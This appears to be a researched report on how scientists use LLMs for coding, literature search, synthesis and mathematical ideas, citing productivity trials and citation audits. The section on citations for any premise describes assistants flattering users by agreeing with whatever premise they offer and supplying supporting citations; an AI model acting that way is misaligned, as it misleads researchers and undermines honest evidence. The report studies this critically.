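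These shares are minimums, since people may not have written down everything they did. In the same survey, 29% said that they regularly use unit tests, the most common kind of automated test. Some of them may have left tests out of their accounts, but more likely they reserve tests for larger programs and don't write them for a plot or a quick merge. This is often reasonable for a plot, since looking at it is the correct way to check whether the bars have the right colours. A high-performance computing practitioner, in thinking out loud's *How I'm thinking about LLMs* (2026), uses LLMs heavily for charts because they are easy to check, but never hands over the analysis itself.

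Debugging is arguably more worrying than plotting. Respondents were least confident in their own checks when debugging, yet it was also the task where running the code was most often the only check. When an error message disappears, the AI may have fixed a typing mistake or changed a step that the scientific result depends on, and running the code looks the same in both cases.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest asking whether a check brings in evidence from outside the exchange with the AI. A hand calculation, a published value, an older version of the program or a colleague's opinion does this, but running the code, looking at the output or asking the same AI to explain itself does not. One respondent made two tiny data files with obvious answers and ran the code on them. In the workshop example, counting the jobs in the first file would have exposed the problem in seconds.

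The researchers' confidence had almost no correlation with the number of checks they reported (0.05), but it did correlate with their confidence in the AI tool (0.33) and in their own ability to do the task alone (0.30). O'Brien and colleagues can't tell whether the researchers were trusting the tool instead of checking, or whether the written accounts were too brief to show a link between confidence and checking.

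People with less than about four years of programming experience trusted the AI more than themselves for the task they described, and those with more experience trusted themselves more, but both groups reported much the same tasks and checks. Beginners therefore seem to use AI for work they couldn't do alone and are least equipped to check.

### How much time do the tools save?

The best-known measurement is now mainly of historical interest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The 16 participating developers had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed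 or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers forecast that AI would cut the time to 76 minutes. After the study, they believed it had cut the time to 80 minutes, but it had actually increased it to 119. Economists and machine-learning experts had forecast about 61 or 62 minutes.

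The slowdown is weak evidence about researchers today. The models are long out of date, and these developers knew their large projects extremely well, whereas many of the scientists in O'Brien's accounts turned to AI because they didn't know the language or library. The gap between the developers' beliefs and their measured speed matters more here, because scientists' reports of working two or three times as fast are also beliefs.

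METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both margins of error include zero. METR considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed the tasks with the most to gain from AI, and METR believes its estimates are probably too low.

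An outside reanalysis of the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives this some support. It estimates a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers apparently have some idea of where AI helps, even if they overestimate how much.

METR has also tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that Claude Code sped up seven staff members' tasks by a factor of 1.5 to 13. It treats this as an upper limit on the real gain, because finishing some tasks in a tenth of the time doesn't make people produce ten times as much value. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, 129 of them academics and PhD students. The median respondent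 reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. For instance, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard that would have taken days by hand but that the project hardly needed. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value.

AI most likely slowed down some experts working on familiar code in early 2025 and most likely speeds up most people who write code now. No trial has yet measured the size of the speedup with the models of late 2026.

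### From faster code to faster research

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

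| Stage of the work | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

A rise of 180% in commits thus became a rise of 30% in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what the AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one can hardly make up for a lack of the other. If both count equally, an assumption made here only for illustration, output at a single stage is

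output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

with both quantities set to 1 before AI. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If the code increases tenfold, output rises by 26%, and an unlimited amount of code gets no further than that.

The comparison is observational, so developers who adopt AI may differ from the others in ways the matching missed. It also concerns software, whereas a scientist's final product is usually a paper. But the results for social scientists were similar. In Anthropic's spring survey, those who used coding agents had not submitted more papers to journals than comparable colleagues. In the later trial, those who received Claude Code started more projects but did not finish more papers.

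A large gain in coding speed can make a small difference to a whole study. Data analysis takes 27.6% of research time, according to SciNet. If all of it were coding, and AI made coding three times as fast, as OpenAI's respondents roughly estimated, the study would take 72.4% + 9.2% = 81.6% of the earlier time, so research would go 1.23 times as fast. If the analysis took no time, research would go 1.38 times as fast. This calculation is rough because only part of data analysis is coding, researchers also write code for other tasks, and AI may speed up those tasks and the writing as well.

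The weakest point of this calculation is its assumption that researchers will keep doing the same studies. In *On Using LLMs in Research* (2026), antble, a computational researcher who began delegating programming in earnest around March 2026, argues that when code takes less work to write, people can test more ideas and drop the weak ones sooner. If so, the gain is in better choices of what to pursue, which counts of papers or hours would not capture for some time. It should be largest where each new question depends on the result of the last run, as in simulation or machine learning. A clinical study that takes two years to recruit patients will finish only slightly earlier, however quickly an agent writes the analysis.

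## How well do they find and summarise published work?

Reading and learning was the largest category of messages in OpenAI's study of scientists, just ahead of writing. A researcher who asks an LLM for an overview of a subject is asking it to do up to four things: find the relevant papers, report what each one contains, work out what they show together, and suggest what to study next. It can do some of these well but not others, and a fluent answer gives little sign of which ones it did badly.

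### How an LLM searches the literature

An LLM without a search tool can't look anything up. If a user asks it for references, it writes them as it writes any other text. The librarian Aaron Tay describes the results as plausible-looking references that the chatbot puts together from patterns in its training data. Most assistants can now search, and a typical search goes roughly like this:

1. The user describes the problem in everyday words, such as "jobs pile up at a machine that is fast enough on average".
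2. The LLM writes several queries and adds terms the user may never have seen, such as "queueing delay" or "service time variability".
3. A search engine returns the closest matches. Some engines compare embeddings, some match words, and many combine the two.
4. Software adds the titles, abstracts or passages to the LLM's input. The LLM discards the ones that don't fit and may search again, using terms that appeared in the others.
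5. The LLM writes an answer with links to the papers.

Newcomers to a field benefit most from the second and fourth steps, which give them the specialist terms they would need to begin a keyword search.

In *Four ways I use LLMs*, an astronomer describes wondering whether changes in a neural network's weight matrices during training could reveal something about how the network learns. The astronomer broke the idea into smaller concepts and gave it to ChatGPT's Deep Research, a mode that runs many searches before it writes a report. Fifteen minutes after having the idea, the astronomer knew that other people had already explored it thoroughly. The tool suited this question because a few good matches were enough to answer it. If the search had found nothing, that would have been much weaker evidence that the idea was new.

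### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of relevant papers that a search finds. Precision is the share of its results that are relevant. Suppose 20 published papers deal with the effect of uneven job lengths on queues. A tool returns 16 papers, and 12 of them are among the 20. Its recall is 12/20, or 60%, and its precision is 12/16, or 75%.

The researcher can throw out the 4 irrelevant papers in a few minutes. The 8 missing papers are a bigger problem because nothing in the results points to them, and one of them may answer the researcher's question. A tool could reach 100% recall by returning every paper in its database, but its precision would be close to zero.

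Readers can estimate precision by checking the results, but measuring recall requires a complete list of the relevant papers, which usually exists only where people have already done a thorough search by hand.

### A search for 102 known articles

Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had such a list for *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* Schultz had earlier led a review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. His team collected 102 articles for the review, published from 1968 to 2023, that contain the exact phrase "Spanish plume". Only 18 discuss the plume in any depth, and the rest mention it in passing.

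In July and August 2026, the researchers gave five tools the same instruction to find the peer-reviewed articles that contain the phrase. The tools were the deep research modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and two agents, Codex and Claude Code, which can operate a browser on the user's computer. Al Kalbani later ran the two agents again after signing in to the University of Manchester's library subscriptions.

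| Tool | Articles found, of 102 | Articles found with library login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 (41%) | 82 (80%) |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 (39%) | not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 (16%) | not tested |
| Claude Code | 15 (15%) | 79 (77%) |
| Claude (web) | 7 (7%) | not tested |

Precision was excellent. Four of the five tools reported only articles that were on the list. Gemini's report gave a total of 35 articles but named only 16, so nobody could check the other 19. Recall was poor. The five tools together found 57 articles. Even among the 18 articles that discuss the plume in depth, the best tool found 12 and the worst found 4.

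The large improvement after the login shows that much of the problem was access, though some of the barriers had nothing to do with payment. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so the agent found none of the society's 11 articles. Codex could access the site and found 8. The publisher Wiley offers older articles from the journal *Weather* only as scanned images, which a text search can't read. The login also let the agents into some sites that had blocked them, so the test can't separate the effect of the subscriptions from the effect of getting past the blocks.

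Older articles were harder to find. Without the login, Codex found 28% of the articles from before 2000 and 59% of those from 2020 onward. With it, Codex found 72% and 74%, so the gap almost vanished. Claude Code found 6% and 33% without the login and 39% and 93% with it, so access doesn't fully explain the gap. A researcher who relies on such a tool may conclude that a topic is newer than it is.

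The test was hard because most of the 102 articles contain the exact phrase only in the body. Web of Science, which covers titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183. The test was also unfair in one respect, because searching for an exact phrase makes no use of search by meaning. Someone who wanted to learn about the plume would need the 18 articles more than the other 84. Each tool ran only once per condition, so luck may explain some of the differences between them. Newer models have come out since August, but they face the same paywalls and blocked requests.

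Other comparisons suggest that AI search and conventional search miss different papers. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, Claude found 21 real and relevant papers that no other tool found, and PubMed, the standard medical database, found 31 that the chatbots missed. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) compared mid-2025 assistants with a human expert. The expert and Gemini found 508 references between them, 183 (36%) of which only the expert found. The assistants also found relevant papers that the expert had missed, which is probably the best argument for AI search at the moment.

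### Results that change between runs

A librarian's search leaves a record that lets a colleague repeat it. In *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, Leon and Kudelka (2026) tested whether searches with AI tools can be repeated in the same way. They ran four widely available tools in 16 runs of up to 20 references each, and compared the results with a baseline that a librarian had built from Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. They also checked each reference's DOI, the permanent identifier that should lead to the article's page.

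When the researchers asked for references in ordinary language, the tools often returned fewer than requested, and some of the DOIs led nowhere or had other faults. The results also overlapped little with the librarian's list. The tools did better when they only had to write a Boolean query, which combines keywords with AND and OR, for example ("queue" OR "waiting line") AND "service time". The researchers then ran the query in Scopus, so the references came from a real database and more of them could pass a check.

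Even so, repeating the same request gave different sets of papers. Leon and Kudelka point out that every reference in a list can be correct even though the list changes from one run to the next. This is a serious defect in a systematic review, where another team should be able to reproduce the search. It matters much less to someone exploring a topic, who can run the search several times and keep everything useful. The audit came out in March 2026 and covered tools that students commonly use, so its failure rates may already overstate those of the best tools in December.

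### Invented references

LLMs still invent many references when they have no search tool. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it. Across all models, 55% of the answers named a paper that doesn't exist, compared with 35% for the five models released in 2026.

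The test may be harder than finding references for ordinary writing. In 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was a made-up one that had appeared in print, so there may be no real paper that fits the sentence. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to answer about half of the time, which is arguably the right response, but 21% of the references it did give were made up.

Many of the real papers came with wrong details. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 77% of its answers, but it got the authors right in only 29% of those. Typically the first author was correct and the co-authors were made up. Models do better on well-studied topics. *New sources of inaccuracy* mentions a test on topics with a broad scientific consensus in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's references were made up.

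Search greatly reduces the problem. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links that ten search tools gave as evidence. Between 3% and 13% of the links were dead and had no record in the Internet Archive, so the pages probably never existed. When the researchers gave GPT-5.1 a small program for checking links, its share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The program checks only that a page exists, not whether it supports the claim.

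These were mostly models from 2025. Al Kalbani and colleagues found no invented articles in the five searches or in the syntheses that their tools wrote in summer 2026, though two search reports listed real articles under the wrong titles. A sixth search, which they excluded because it used their own dataset, included one article that doesn't exist. Current tools with search are therefore more likely to get details wrong than to invent papers.

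In an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, Topaz's team found that one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 contained at least one invented reference, up from one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Topaz told the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 that the idea for the audit came after an AI tool added an invented reference to a commentary. Topaz missed it while checking the references, but a journal editor noticed it.

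Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) that papers from 2025 in four large archives contain about 147,000 invented references. For PubMed Central, which Topaz's team also used, they estimate 8,140 in August 2025 alone, compared with the 4,046 that Topaz's team found in its whole audit, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026).

Different methods explain at least part of this gap. Topaz's team looked for individual references it could identify as invented, and surely missed some. Zhao and colleagues counted all references that match nothing in the databases and subtracted the share that already matched nothing before LLMs became common. Their estimate would therefore also include any other kind of reference that has become harder to match since then.

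Automated checks can greatly overstate how many citations are invented. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects an earlier audit by İlter, which reported that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys about LLMs could not be traced. The software had read the citations from PDF files and garbled many of them. Using the original source files instead, İlter found that only 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were invented. Most of the 13 combined the subject of a real paper with invented authors, and two had the real paper's correct identifier, so a check of the identifier alone would have approved those two.

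In most fields, well below 1% of the references in published papers are invented, but the share is rising. Peer review removes few of them. Zhao and colleagues found that 85% of the invented references in preprints on the biology archive bioRxiv were still there in the journal version.

### Reading one paper

In the second part of the Spanish plume test, Al Kalbani and colleagues gave all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google assistant that answers from documents the user uploads. Each tool had to fill in a database with one row per article, recording how the article used the term and giving a quotation with its page number. The researchers then compared some columns with the database behind the original review and checked every quotation against the article.

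| | Codex | NotebookLM | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-depth articles recognised, of 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Passing mentions mistaken for in-depth articles, of 84 | 66 | 65 | 34 |
| Precision for in-depth articles | 21% | 22% | 35% |
| Quotations that matched word for word | 100 of 100 | 94 of 101 | 101 of 101 |

Codex labelled 84 articles as in-depth and was right about 18 of them, a precision of 21%. Its recall was 100%. The search, by contrast, had high precision and low recall. A researcher who used Codex's labels to decide what to read would miss none of the in-depth articles but would still have to read most of the articles.

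The tools copied text from the articles almost perfectly but were poor at judging the role a sentence played in an article. For example, an article on hailstorms may mention the Spanish plume only once, as a possible cause. To classify that mention correctly, a reader has to see that the article's argument doesn't depend on it. The line between essential and incidental mentions is partly a matter of opinion, and Schultz's own team drew it, but 66 disagreements out of 84 are too many to explain that way.

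The tools also had trouble with facts they had to recognise in an article. According to the review's database, seven articles describe a trough ahead of a cold front. NotebookLM identified six of them but wrongly included 33 other articles. Codex included none wrongly but found only one of the seven.

### Putting many papers together

Al Kalbani and colleagues also asked the same three tools to synthesise the literature on ten themes, such as where the air comes from and what the articles agree on. The tools again had all 102 articles, so paywalls could not affect the result. Schultz and Alexandra Anderson-Frey, a storm specialist who had not worked on the earlier review, rated the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written each one.

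Both raters gave every tool a higher average for accuracy than for insight. Anderson-Frey's averages for insight were between 2.3 and 2.5 out of 5, and she described the texts as "fine, but quite uninsightful". Schultz's were higher, at 3.2 for Codex, 3.4 for NotebookLM and 4.2 for Claude Code. The paper concludes that the tools did not synthesise the literature effectively, which is a bit stronger than these ratings justify, since 4.2 is a good mark. The two raters gave the same score only 24% of the time.

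The particular mistakes are more informative than the ratings:

- NotebookLM's text claimed "absolute consensus" on one point, although the instructions forbade the tools to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it.
- One text described the plume as a warm, moist layer. In the original definition from 1968, the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer.
- One text had a warm conveyor belt, a current of warm air, bringing in cooler air.
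- No text recognised that Spain lies on the air's path from Africa, which is central to the debate about where the plume comes from.

The moist plume is the most instructive mistake, because several of the 102 articles make it too. The text reported those articles correctly, so anyone who checked its citations would have found the claim there. To notice the error, a reader has to see that these articles contradict the original definition and know which version makes physical sense. The first section counted the ability to notice contradictions as part of a working mental model.

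A synthesis of published work is harder to check than a list of papers. A researcher can check a list one paper at a time, and a bad entry doesn't spoil the others. A synthesis includes claims about the papers as a group, for instance that they agree or that a dispute is settled, and a researcher can't confirm such a claim from any single paper.

The instructions probably made the texts duller than necessary. They penalised unsupported statements in several ways and never asked for an interpretation, so summarising was the safest way to comply. Al Kalbani and colleagues acknowledge this. They tried only one set of instructions and tested only general-purpose tools, although specialised tools for literature reviews exist.

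LLMs come much closer to experts when a formula does the synthesis. A meta-analysis combines the numerical results of many studies into one estimate, in essence a weighted average in which precise studies count for more:

pooled effect = sum of (weight × effect) / sum of weights

*AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of LLM agents that carries out an entire meta-analysis, from the search strategy and the screening of studies to the final calculation. The system's pooled effects were similar to those in meta-analyses by experts, each of which can take a team months.

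Agreement on the pooled effect is a weak test, however, because a system can miss a relevant study and still get close to the right figure. Suppose that ten studies of equal weight have an average effect of 0.30, and a system misses one that found 0.50. The average of the other nine is 0.28, which is close to 0.30 even though a tenth of the evidence is missing. The missing study may also be the one that would have led an expert to ask why its result was so different.

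### Citations for any premise

Some users complain more about how easily an LLM finds support for a claim than about its errors. The blogger Ben Stolovitz, whom Willison (2025) quotes, uses LLMs as "secondary librarians" and says they reliably find sources he had missed. He still distrusts them because, in his experience, ChatGPT "readily agrees with any premise you hand it" and then supplies citations.

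Part of this is true of any search, since someone who types a claim into a search engine gets pages that contain the claim. But a search engine leaves the user to judge those pages, while an assistant gives a conclusion along with its sources, and its training toward answers that people like makes it more likely to agree with the claim. Some systems may also write the answer before looking for evidence. Maarten de Rijke, a professor of information retrieval, told Communications of the ACM's *In Search of Better Search* that this happens in many cases.

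The queue example shows how this can mislead even when every reference is real. Serving the newest job first leaves the average wait unchanged, but suppose a researcher believes it lengthens the wait and asks for papers showing that the order of service affects waiting times. Many papers do show this, because serving the shortest job first cuts the average. The researcher then has real citations that seem to support a false belief. A neutral question, such as "when does the order of service change the average wait?", would be more likely to bring up the difference between the two rules.

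Existing studies only partly test the complaint that AI tools will find support for any claim. *AI generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors* describes a test of 303 questions in which between a quarter and nearly half of the claims made by AI search tools had no support in the sources they cited. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, found more invalid references when they imposed stricter citation requirements, so demanding a citation for everything may backfire. Labenbacher (2026) found that free tools can't reliably flag retracted papers, which makes it easier to find support for a discredited claim. A direct test would give a tool pairs of opposite premises and count how often it finds citations for both.

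### Suggesting what to study next

The last of the ten themes in the Spanish plume test was gaps in the research. NotebookLM listed four gaps that the articles had already named. Codex and Claude Code also inferred gaps from what the articles lacked. For example, both proposed tracing the origin of the air across many events, which the published review also recommends. Schultz mainly criticised all three tools for straying into topics broader than the plume.

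This result is better than the ratings for insight suggest, but the evidence is thin, with one answer per tool and two raters. The review had also been public for more than a year, so its recommendations may have been in the models' training data, as Al Kalbani and colleagues point out. Other themes in the instructions already pointed to weaknesses the review had identified, including the confusion over the term and the poor evidence for where the air comes from.

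### Which steps a researcher can rely on

Of these steps, language models are most reliable at extracting what a single paper states, provided the researcher asks for a quotation and a page number. A short script can then check every quotation, as in the Spanish plume test. Models cannot yet reliably judge how much a paper matters to a question, even when given the full text.

Tools with search can be relied on to find some of the relevant papers, but not all of them. That is enough for getting started in an unfamiliar field or discovering that an idea is old. Anyone writing a systematic review, or claiming that nobody has studied a question, should at least give the tool access to a library, search the databases separately and look for older articles by hand.

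LLMs synthesise published work reliably only when the method is as fixed as in a meta-analysis, and even then the choice of studies needs to be checked. In other cases, the claims in the synthesis need to be verified. Newcomers to a field have the most to gain from a good synthesis, but they are the least able to spot mistakes in one because they don't yet know the literature.

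## What do researchers report when they ask for help with ideas and concepts?

Researchers have no test for an explanation or an idea as quick as running code or opening a reference, so most of the evidence on conceptual help consists of their accounts of their own work. These accounts seem to conflict, mainly because researchers ask for different things. Some want an LLM to explain other people's work, while others want it to check a statement of their own, solve a problem outright, or come up with an original concept. Many report useful checks and quick access to known facts. Their experience with explanations and solutions is more mixed, and reports of original concepts are rare.

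### One mathematician, two assessments

Aaron Pixton, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, has written two reports on how useful LLMs are to his research, both titled *Large Language Models in Math*. They date from August 2025 (Pixton, 2025) and August 2026 (Pixton, 2026), so they show change over that year as well as his opinions.

By August 2026 one mathematician used LLMs fairly often but didn't think they sped up his research by more than 15% or so. The bottleneck was his own understanding of the mathematics, which depended mostly on how long he had thought about it, alone or with other mathematicians. LLMs saved him time on code and literature searches, but those had never taken up much of his time.

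This can be consistent with the larger gains that other scientists report, because they may have equally good tools but have spent more of their time on work that AI now speeds up. Suppose LLMs make code and literature work three times as fast and don't affect the speed of anything else. An overall gain of 15% would then mean that this work used to take about a fifth of Pixton's time, or 13% if LLMs did it instantly. The scientists in OpenAI's survey thought they worked 1.9 times as fast, which is possible only if at least 47% of their time went on work that AI now speeds up.

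| Use | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code to explore examples | Helpful | Helpful, and a coding agent also handles follow-up requests |
| Finding papers | Helpful | Helpful as a starting point |
| Explaining papers or theory | Unhelpful | Mostly unhelpful |
| Checking his own statements | Not among the uses he lists | Helpful |
| Proving things | Unhelpful | Seldom helpful, though an attempt may contain a useful remark |

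In 2025 Pixton described LLMs as extremely well-read but without deep understanding. On topics he knew well, they answered his first question mostly correctly, with the standard definitions, but after a follow-up or two they mixed up different definitions and confidently stated false things. The following year he began using them for sanity checks, asking whether a statement of his own has an obvious error, counterexample or standard proof.

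### Checking the researcher's own statement

Pixton typically asks for a sanity check when he has been thinking alone and has reached a statement he doesn't fully understand. Sometimes he doesn't know whether it is true, or he has two statements that both seem true but contradict each other. Other times he is fairly sure a standard argument exists but has forgotten it.

His example of a forgotten argument concerns convex polytopes, the counterparts of convex polygons in any number of dimensions. One can always cut a polytope into simplices (triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional relatives) without adding new corners. For a polygon, one can draw lines from one corner to all the others. In higher dimensions, one can pick a corner, use the same method to cut up the faces that don't touch it, and join each piece to the corner. A mathematician can see within a minute that this works.

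In the queue with 9 arrivals an hour, a researcher might wrongly suspect that halving the variability of the service times halves the wait. A good reply would put C = 0.5 into the general formula, which gives a fall from 54 minutes to about 34, compared with 27 under the researcher's claim. Again, the researcher can confirm the answer almost immediately.

Asking takes work because Pixton has to write a self-contained description of a problem that may have its own definitions and conventions. A serious reply from one of the strongest models can take up to three hours, so he tends to ask when he is about to take a break anyway.

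He also finds that writing the description often makes the matter clear to him, so he no longer needs the reply. He would presumably get part of the benefit by writing to a colleague who never answered. He considers the rest of the benefit fairly small, because he checks his own statements as he goes and would do so without an LLM.

The sanity checks work well because Pixton can see at a glance whether the LLM has found something. If it replies that the statement is true but requires a long argument from deep results, he has to check the answer, and that may not be worth his time. In 2025 his general principle was that LLMs are most useful where their output is easy to verify. A counterexample is easy to verify even when the subject is abstract, so sanity checks are the closest that conceptual work comes to a checkable task.

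### Explaining other people's work

Pixton has had little success with LLMs as explainers. He finds that their mathematical writing is either bloated with unimportant details, without showing which details matter, or so condensed that it becomes wrong or meaningless. He calls reading LLM summaries of papers "one of the most dangerous things you can do", because the reader may miss a condition that the main result depends on.

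For instance, a summary of the earlier result about the order of service in a queue could easily omit the condition that the server doesn't choose jobs by length. A reader might then apply the result to a server that takes the shortest job first.

One exception is that an LLM can help Pixton clear up a confusion that remains after he has read a paper. He counts this as a form of sanity check, since he already has a picture of the paper and wants to know what is wrong with that picture.

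antble, the computational researcher who began delegating code in 2026, is more positive about explanations and finds that physics, chemistry and mathematics are now much easier to start learning, because people can learn just what they need when they need it. That suits someone with a concrete problem to solve. antble also warns that anyone who scans a problem and quickly dismisses it as unpromising loses the understanding that comes only from struggling with it.

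One PhD student whose research uses interviews wrote for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) that they couldn't find any good use for LLMs and did the literature review, the writing and the interview analysis without them. The student, who began in 2022, joked about being used to "outdated practices like reading and writing".

On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, several users have debated whether an LLM can give a newcomer the right overall picture of a subject. One, who had used an LLM to learn how datacentres protect themselves, argued that LLMs may invent details but seldom invent the general picture of an established field, because they have absorbed the way its experts talk. Another had relied on an LLM for a research project in February 2025, but concluded after further reading without it that the overall picture had been very misleading, and stopped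 using LLMs for open-ended learning. A participant who had asked about reproductive biology objected that people usually admit when they don't know a specialised subject, and LLMs do so much less often.

The disagreement may be partly due to timing, because the more optimistic user had noticed a large improvement in the preceding six months. The type of question probably matters too. Standard terms and distinctions appear in thousands of texts, but Pixton wants to know which details of one particular paper are important, and few texts, if any, may discuss that. One weakness of the optimistic reports is that a newcomer given a wrong picture will usually be as satisfied as one given a right picture, at least until they read something else.

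### Solving the problem outright

In 2025 Pixton had two objections to LLM proofs. The first was that they take a lot of work to check. A human proof usually has a few places where an error is likely, so a reader can concentrate on those, but in an LLM proof any line may be wrong. One LLM proof treated odd and even values of a whole number n separately. In the even case it continued with "Since n/2 is odd", which is false when n is divisible by 4 (if n is 12, n/2 is 6), and this assumption made the problem trivial.

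His second objection was that LLMs used only very standard techniques and never seemed to have an idea tailored to the problem. A year later he no longer puts it so strongly, citing two important problems that LLMs solved with seemingly little human help. He adds that such successes obscure a low success rate on problems that people have reason to believe are hard. His own problems are often open-ended, such as finding a good formula for some quantity or a clear way to describe a space's cohomology (an algebraic summary of its shape, including its holes). LLMs seem to have more trouble with these than with proving or disproving a definite statement.

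When he does give an LLM a hard problem, he is mostly hoping for something interesting along the way. One recent case shows what this can look like:

1. Pixton wanted to prove a statement he cared about. He asked an LLM to try a specific approach, which he had thought of himself.
2. The LLM returned a purported proof with four nontrivial steps.
3. The first step contained a small observation about the problem that he had not made before.
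4. Each of the other three steps depended on a lemma (an intermediate result) that was very believable but had a sketchy or incorrect justification.
5. He spent a few days trying to understand the lemmas and to get the LLM to repair them.
6. He gave up on the LLM's approach and found a better argument of his own to replace all three.

He thinks he should have taken the observation from the first step and ignored the rest. He has rarely received a useful observation this concrete, and he finds such requests worthwhile mainly because the first paragraph or so of a reply may show him another way of looking at the problem.

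Pixton lost far more time to the believable lemmas than the observation saved him in reading. An obviously bad proof would have been better, because he would have stopped at once. The credit is also hard to divide, since he chose the problem and the approach and ended up proving most of it himself. A theorist on LessWrong had earlier described much the same pattern, in which LLMs occasionally produced an insight useful for research, but only after the theorist had done about 90% of the work of setting up the problem.

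Pixton gives LLMs many side questions that come up while he is thinking about a more important problem, and he says they are probably the wrong questions to ask. Even a correct answer may therefore be of little use to him, so he may not try very hard to verify a long one. He would still have to work out the right question to ask.

### Known facts under unfamiliar names

An LLM can help with a concept by finding that someone else has already developed it. In Pixton's main example, from August 2025, his work in algebraic geometry suggested a general fact about graphs.

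A graph here is a set of points, called vertices, with lines joining some of them. A spanning tree is a set of these lines that connects all the vertices without forming a loop. A triangle has three spanning trees, one for each side that can be left out. Pixton's work suggested that every finite connected graph should have a natural vector space of polynomials, with variables that correspond to the vertices, and that the rank of this space should equal the number of spanning trees. The rank is the number of independent polynomials needed to build all the others.

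For the triangle, the polynomials of the form

a + b·x + c·y

would do, where x and y belong to two of the three vertices. There are three coefficients to choose, so the rank is three. With four vertices and every possible line between them, the number of spanning trees is already 16. Anyone can list 16 independent polynomials, so the hard part of the question is the word "natural", which asks for one rule that gives a suitable space for every graph.

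A keyword search is unlikely to find such a rule. Mathematicians know one closely related construction through "parking functions", a term nobody would think to search for. Pixton described the space he expected, and the LLM suggested a few papers, which turned out to include the concept he was missing. He still had to read the papers and follow their citations himself, and the LLM contributed no new mathematics.

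Theorists who work on AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, describe this as the main use of LLMs in their field. A LessWrong thread, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, opened with the hope that AIs could search for insights and explain them to skilled people. Agent foundations is the part of alignment research that tries to define concepts such as agency and optimisation mathematically.

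One commenter said that when they and a colleague are working, the colleague tries to hand something to an LLM at least once a day on average. LLMs worked best for them as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding known facts that were relevant to the work. Occasionally an LLM could combine a few such facts to complete a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything novel, LLMs were still almost always useless to them, because they strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense.

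A follow-up in the same thread, posted after Anthropic released Claude Fable in 2026, reported that Claude Code had begun to speed up the pair's coding dramatically even before the release. It could write simple empirical tests well, but its taste was mediocre and they would not let it run unattended on research code. Apart from coding, LLMs were "still mostly Google Search Plus Plus". Another participant saw no significant difference with Fable or OpenAI's Sol but admitted to having become lazy about testing. A third said both models were definitely better at what earlier ones already did fairly well, but left open whether they were better at novel theory.

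### Why errors cluster where researchers need help

An LLM can answer most questions accurately and still fail on nearly all the questions a particular researcher needs to ask. In early 2025, a researcher who had persistently tried to use LLMs for research wrote on LessWrong that the rate of invented answers seemed to approach 100% whenever an accurate answer would have been useful. The researcher found the rate acceptably low in established mathematics, unless the LLM was asked for new implications, such as applying a known idea to a new example. They also thought LLMs could make a great study partner for someone new to a subfield.

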